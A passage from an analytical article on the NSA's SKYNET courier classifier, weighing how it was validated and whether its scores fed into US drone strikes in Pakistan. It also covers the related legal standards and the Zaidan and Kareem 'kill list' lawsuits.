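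Review works best when the reviewer has different information from the classifier. If the classifier flags a man because he travels like a courier, and an analyst then finds the same travel suspicious, the second judgment adds little. A commenter on Felten's post foresaw that an agency could learn only which flagged people still looked guilty after investigation, and that investigators who trusted the classifier would tend to find something suspicious. The analysts who reviewed Zaidan could see his employer's name and still presented him as one of the program's results.

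The NSA could have tested the untasked names more fairly by mixing some of them with randomly chosen people who traveled just as much, then asking analysts to investigate everyone without knowing who had scored highly. If the high scorers had turned out to be couriers more often than the other travelers, the NSA would have had evidence that the program was finding new couriers, and a first estimate of its precision. The analysts reported no such comparison. *Needle in a Haystack* describes a smaller precaution of this kind, in which experts saw the suspicious cells in no particular order so that the ranking would not influence them.

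## Whether the scores led to drone strikes

Gerwitz quotes the Ars Technica headline as "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people". Many readers repeated the claim without the "may". One tweeted that the American government was using "a poorly trained spam filter" to assassinate people automatically.

That reading combines three claims: that the NSA validated its classifier badly, that officials used the scores to decide whom to strike, and that innocent people died as a result. Ball's expertise bears on the first claim. The second requires evidence of how officials chose their targets, and the third requires at least one case in which a score led to a strike on the wrong person. No such evidence or case appears to be public.

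Poor validation of a classifier doesn't by itself show that its scores led to deaths, because officials might ignore them. Innocent people could also be killed if officials acted on a well-validated classifier, since most of its flags would still be false alarms.

### The case for a link

People who think the scores fed into strikes often cite Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA from 1999 to 2005 and the CIA from 2006 to 2009. He said "We kill people based on metadata" in a debate at Johns Hopkins University on 1 April 2014, which the student newspaper covered in *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security* (Jeffery, 2014). According to the legal site Just Security, his opponent, the law professor David Cole, had just quoted a former NSA general counsel as saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content".

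Hayden agreed with the quotation, made his remark about killing, and added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." ABC News, in *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014), took "this metadata" to mean the NSA's records of Americans' phone calls. Hayden then said the agency could not use those records to work out someone's social network or patterns of behavior.

Hayden's qualification does not rule out SKYNET, because the analysts did with Pakistani records what he said the agency did not do with American ones. But killing someone "based on metadata" can mean choosing him because of his phone records, or using his phone to find him after choosing him for other reasons. Hayden did not say which he meant, and he had left the CIA about three years before the date on the courier slides.

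Caitlin Hayden, a spokeswoman for the White House's National Security Council, would not tell The Intercept whether the government ever ordered strikes without human intelligence, meaning information from people rather than intercepted signals. Her refusal appears in a February 2014 article that Transcend republished.

The NSA helped the CIA find people to kill. In October 2013 The Washington Post used Snowden's documents to describe the hunt for Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative and courier. A drone strike killed him in Pakistan in October 2012, four months after the date on the SKYNET slides. An NSA unit had spent a year tracking Ghul and his courier network by breaking into computers and other systems. An email from his wife about her living conditions then confirmed the household's location.

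The Post did not mention SKYNET, and the NSA did not need a classifier to discover Ghul, whom the CIA had held in a secret prison years earlier. His case is good evidence that NSA intelligence led to strikes at the time of the courier experiment. But the intelligence the Post described came mainly from intrusions aimed at a known man, not from scoring the phones of a whole population.

### What the death toll can show

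The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, counted US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 onward. Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan* gives the totals as at least 430 strikes and 2,515 to 4,026 people killed, including 424 to 969 civilians.

Most of these deaths came too early for the courier classifier to have caused them. Woods and Serle (2012) counted 334 strikes by the end of June 2012, the month of the slides, which is more than three quarters of the final total and leaves 96 for later years. Ross, Woods and Serle (2013) counted 48 strikes in 2012, with 246 to 397 deaths, or about five to eight per strike. At that rate, the remaining 96 strikes would have killed roughly 500 to 800 people, including militants. Even if every later target had come from the classifier, those strikes could hardly have killed thousands of innocent people in Pakistan.

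The NSA may have been using other parts of SKYNET by late 2011, but the strikes had already peaked in 2010.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US drone strikes in Pakistan* lists the date, place and casualties of each strike but has no column for how the CIA chose the target, so the data can't show which of the later deaths, if any, involved SKYNET. Ross and colleagues thought that by the end of 2012 the CIA had apparently abandoned "signature strikes", attacks on suspected militants who fit certain patterns of behavior. Almost all the recent attacks had been on named leaders.

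Killing someone because of a high SKYNET score would have been much like a signature strike, so this trend is evidence against the idea that the CIA was targeting people from a list of high scorers. The scores could still have led to strikes less directly, if analysts followed a flagged courier to a named leader whom the CIA then killed.

Officials might also not have noticed if a false alarm had killed someone. In 2016 the US government estimated that its 473 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya from 2009 to 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau estimated 380 to 801, according to an article that Transcend republished. Their minimum estimates of total deaths were much closer, at 2,436 for the government and 2,753 for the Bureau, so they disagreed mainly about how many of the dead were non-combatants.

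Part of the explanation may be how the administration counted the dead. Ross and colleagues recount that it treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths, a rule the New York Times revealed in May 2012. If a strike killed a man whom the classifier had wrongly flagged, officials would normally have recorded him as a combatant, and the analysts would never have learned of their mistake.

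### Leads, experiments and human analysts

According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, Martin Robbins questioned in the Guardian whether and how officials had used SKYNET's output to choose targets. Robbins argued that the people flagged were leads to follow. Gerwitz reports that Robbins also argued that the slides described an experiment the NSA had not yet put into operation.

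The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows why an agency might want to keep a courier alive. Ghul told interrogators about a trusted courier known as al-Kuwaiti, and the CIA later followed al-Kuwaiti to bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad. But couriers could still be killed in strikes, as Ghul was, although by then the NSA considered him al-Qaeda's chief of military operations.

Zaidan, the journalist the analysts presented as a top result, may have been useful in the same way. In a 2010 letter that The Intercept quotes, bin Laden warned that someone might be monitoring journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", though he doubted the United States had killed anyone by watching Zaidan. Zaidan was still alive in August 2025, when, according to Jordan Daily, Syria's transitional president made him a media adviser. A high score therefore did not automatically lead to a strike, at least for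 a famous journalist the analysts could identify.

Robbins's point about the experiment is convincing for the random forest as of June 2012, when the analysts called their results preliminary. It doesn't show what the NSA did with the method over the next few years, and it doesn't cover the travel searches in the wider SKYNET program.

Jim Treinen, an outsider to the program and a vice president at the security company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was probably advisory. He based this guess on how seldom businesses and militaries let an algorithm alone make a crucial decision. He expected human analysts to make the final decision, "or at least I would hope so".

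### How doubt could enter a strike decision

Just Security also thought it unlikely that officials used SKYNET alone to select targets. That would have raised nearly the same legal problems as autonomous weapons, because the human in the loop would have exercised no real judgment. Officials more probably combined metadata with other intelligence, as the US had done in Afghanistan. In that case there is no particular legal reason to treat a score differently from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong. Even an advisory score can contribute to a wrongful death, so it matters how much weight officials give each source.

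Suppose the classifier flags a man's phone, and an informant who is 20 times as likely to name a real courier as an innocent man then names him. If one flagged phone in 89 belongs to a courier, as in the earlier calculation with 100 couriers, the chance that the man is a courier is now about 19%. An official who wrongly believed that the flag alone meant a 50% chance would put it at 95%. He would feel almost certain, and could truthfully say that he had not relied on the algorithm alone.

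Even a correct identification would not make the courier a lawful target. Just Security points out that membership in a suspect network is not enough under the law of war. A civilian becomes a lawful target by taking a direct part in hostilities, which depends largely on what he does. The NSA's classifier measured how closely a person's phone use resembled a courier's. Just Security was concerned that relying heavily on such data could replace the legal test with one based on a person's associations.

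States also disagree about how to treat a person who might be a civilian. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The US Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* said that customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, contained no such presumption. It said commanders had to decide in good faith on the information available, and warned that a presumption might require more certainty than war allows. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a middle position, that an attacker must carefully assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack".

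In July 2023, the Defense Department revised its Law of War Manual to recognize a legal duty to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced the revision in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). Leading experts had called the department's earlier position a "clear error", according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). Another contributor to Articles of War was more critical of the change, calling the civilian presumption a "misnomer".

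Under such a presumption, a flag that is right about 1% of the time could not justify a strike by itself, but without one, an official who sincerely overestimated the flag's accuracy might meet the good-faith standard. But the manual gives only the Defense Department's view, and the CIA ran the strikes in Pakistan, most of them before the manual was first published.

Gerwitz thought the argument about the algorithm was a distraction. He wrote that blaming the government's killings on inadequate software implies that fixing the software would prevent them. He wanted people to ask whether remote killing is morally sound and whether the officials who order it give enough weight to the risk to innocent lives.

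Better validation would not answer those questions. But if officials used the scores, they were responsible for weighing the error rate as part of the risk, so Ball's criticism would apply to them as well as to the analysts. In practice, it might be hard to hold anyone to account. According to Just Security, when many people and several agencies contribute to a strike, it becomes difficult to identify where a mistake violated the law.

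### The Zaidan and Kareem lawsuit

Zaidan tried to show in court that SKYNET was linked to drone strikes. In March 2017 he and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued President Trump, the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies. Both men believed they were on a "Kill List" of people the government had approved for lethal action.

Zaidan based his claim on the leaked slides. He reasoned that because SKYNET had used his metadata to identify him as a potential terrorist, the government had also put him on the Kill List. The government objected that he could not rely on a purportedly classified document. The district court in Washington rejected that objection and assumed, for the ruling, that he was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists.

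The court still dismissed Zaidan's claims in June 2018 for lack of standing, meaning that he had not plausibly alleged an injury that would entitle him to sue. It found that only speculation connected a SKYNET list to the Kill List. Zaidan had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. He did not appeal (Henderson 2021, *Kareem v. Haspel*). The website Spyscape nevertheless states as fact that his movements earned him a place on a "Kill List".

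Kareem inferred that the United States was trying to kill him because he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes in Syria in the summer of 2016, so his claim did not depend on SKYNET. The district court allowed three of his constitutional claims to proceed. The government then offered to review a written submission from him, but he declined and asked to see the information it already had so he could rebut it.

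Kareem wanted to know whether the government had targeted him, on what evidence and by what process, and whether it had tried to kill him in the five strikes. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold information that could endanger national security if disclosed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Kareem v. Haspel*, on that basis in September 2019. The court acknowledged that his need for the information was "unquestionably strong" but held that no private interest could override a properly invoked privilege.

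In January 2021 the appeals court ended the case for a different reason, concluding that Kareem lacked standing too. Several countries and armed groups were fighting in Syria the summer of the strikes, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, writing for the court, found that he had not plausibly alleged that the United States had carried out any of the five strikes or aimed one at him. She thought forces on the Syrian government's side were more likely responsible. The court vacated the earlier dismissal and did not decide whether the state secrets privilege applied. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021).

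The judges ruled on what the plaintiffs had to allege and what the government could keep secret. They did not decide whether either man was on a Kill List or whether officials had used SKYNET to choose targets, and the government never had to give the plaintiffs any evidence about its targeting. Zaidan lost because he could not connect SKYNET to a strike, but only the government would have had the records to show such a connection, so his loss is weak evidence that there was none.

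### SKYNET after the slides

No public disclosure up to December 2026 appears to show what the NSA did with the courier classifier after June 2012. When The Intercept published the slides in 2015, the agency declined to answer detailed questions about SKYNET and about how the NSA used information on the people the program identified.

The inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA completed a joint evaluation of the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence in October 2022. By March 2024 the government had not released this evaluation either, even in declassified form, according to a records request by the ACLU (2024). It is not known whether the evaluation covered SKYNET.
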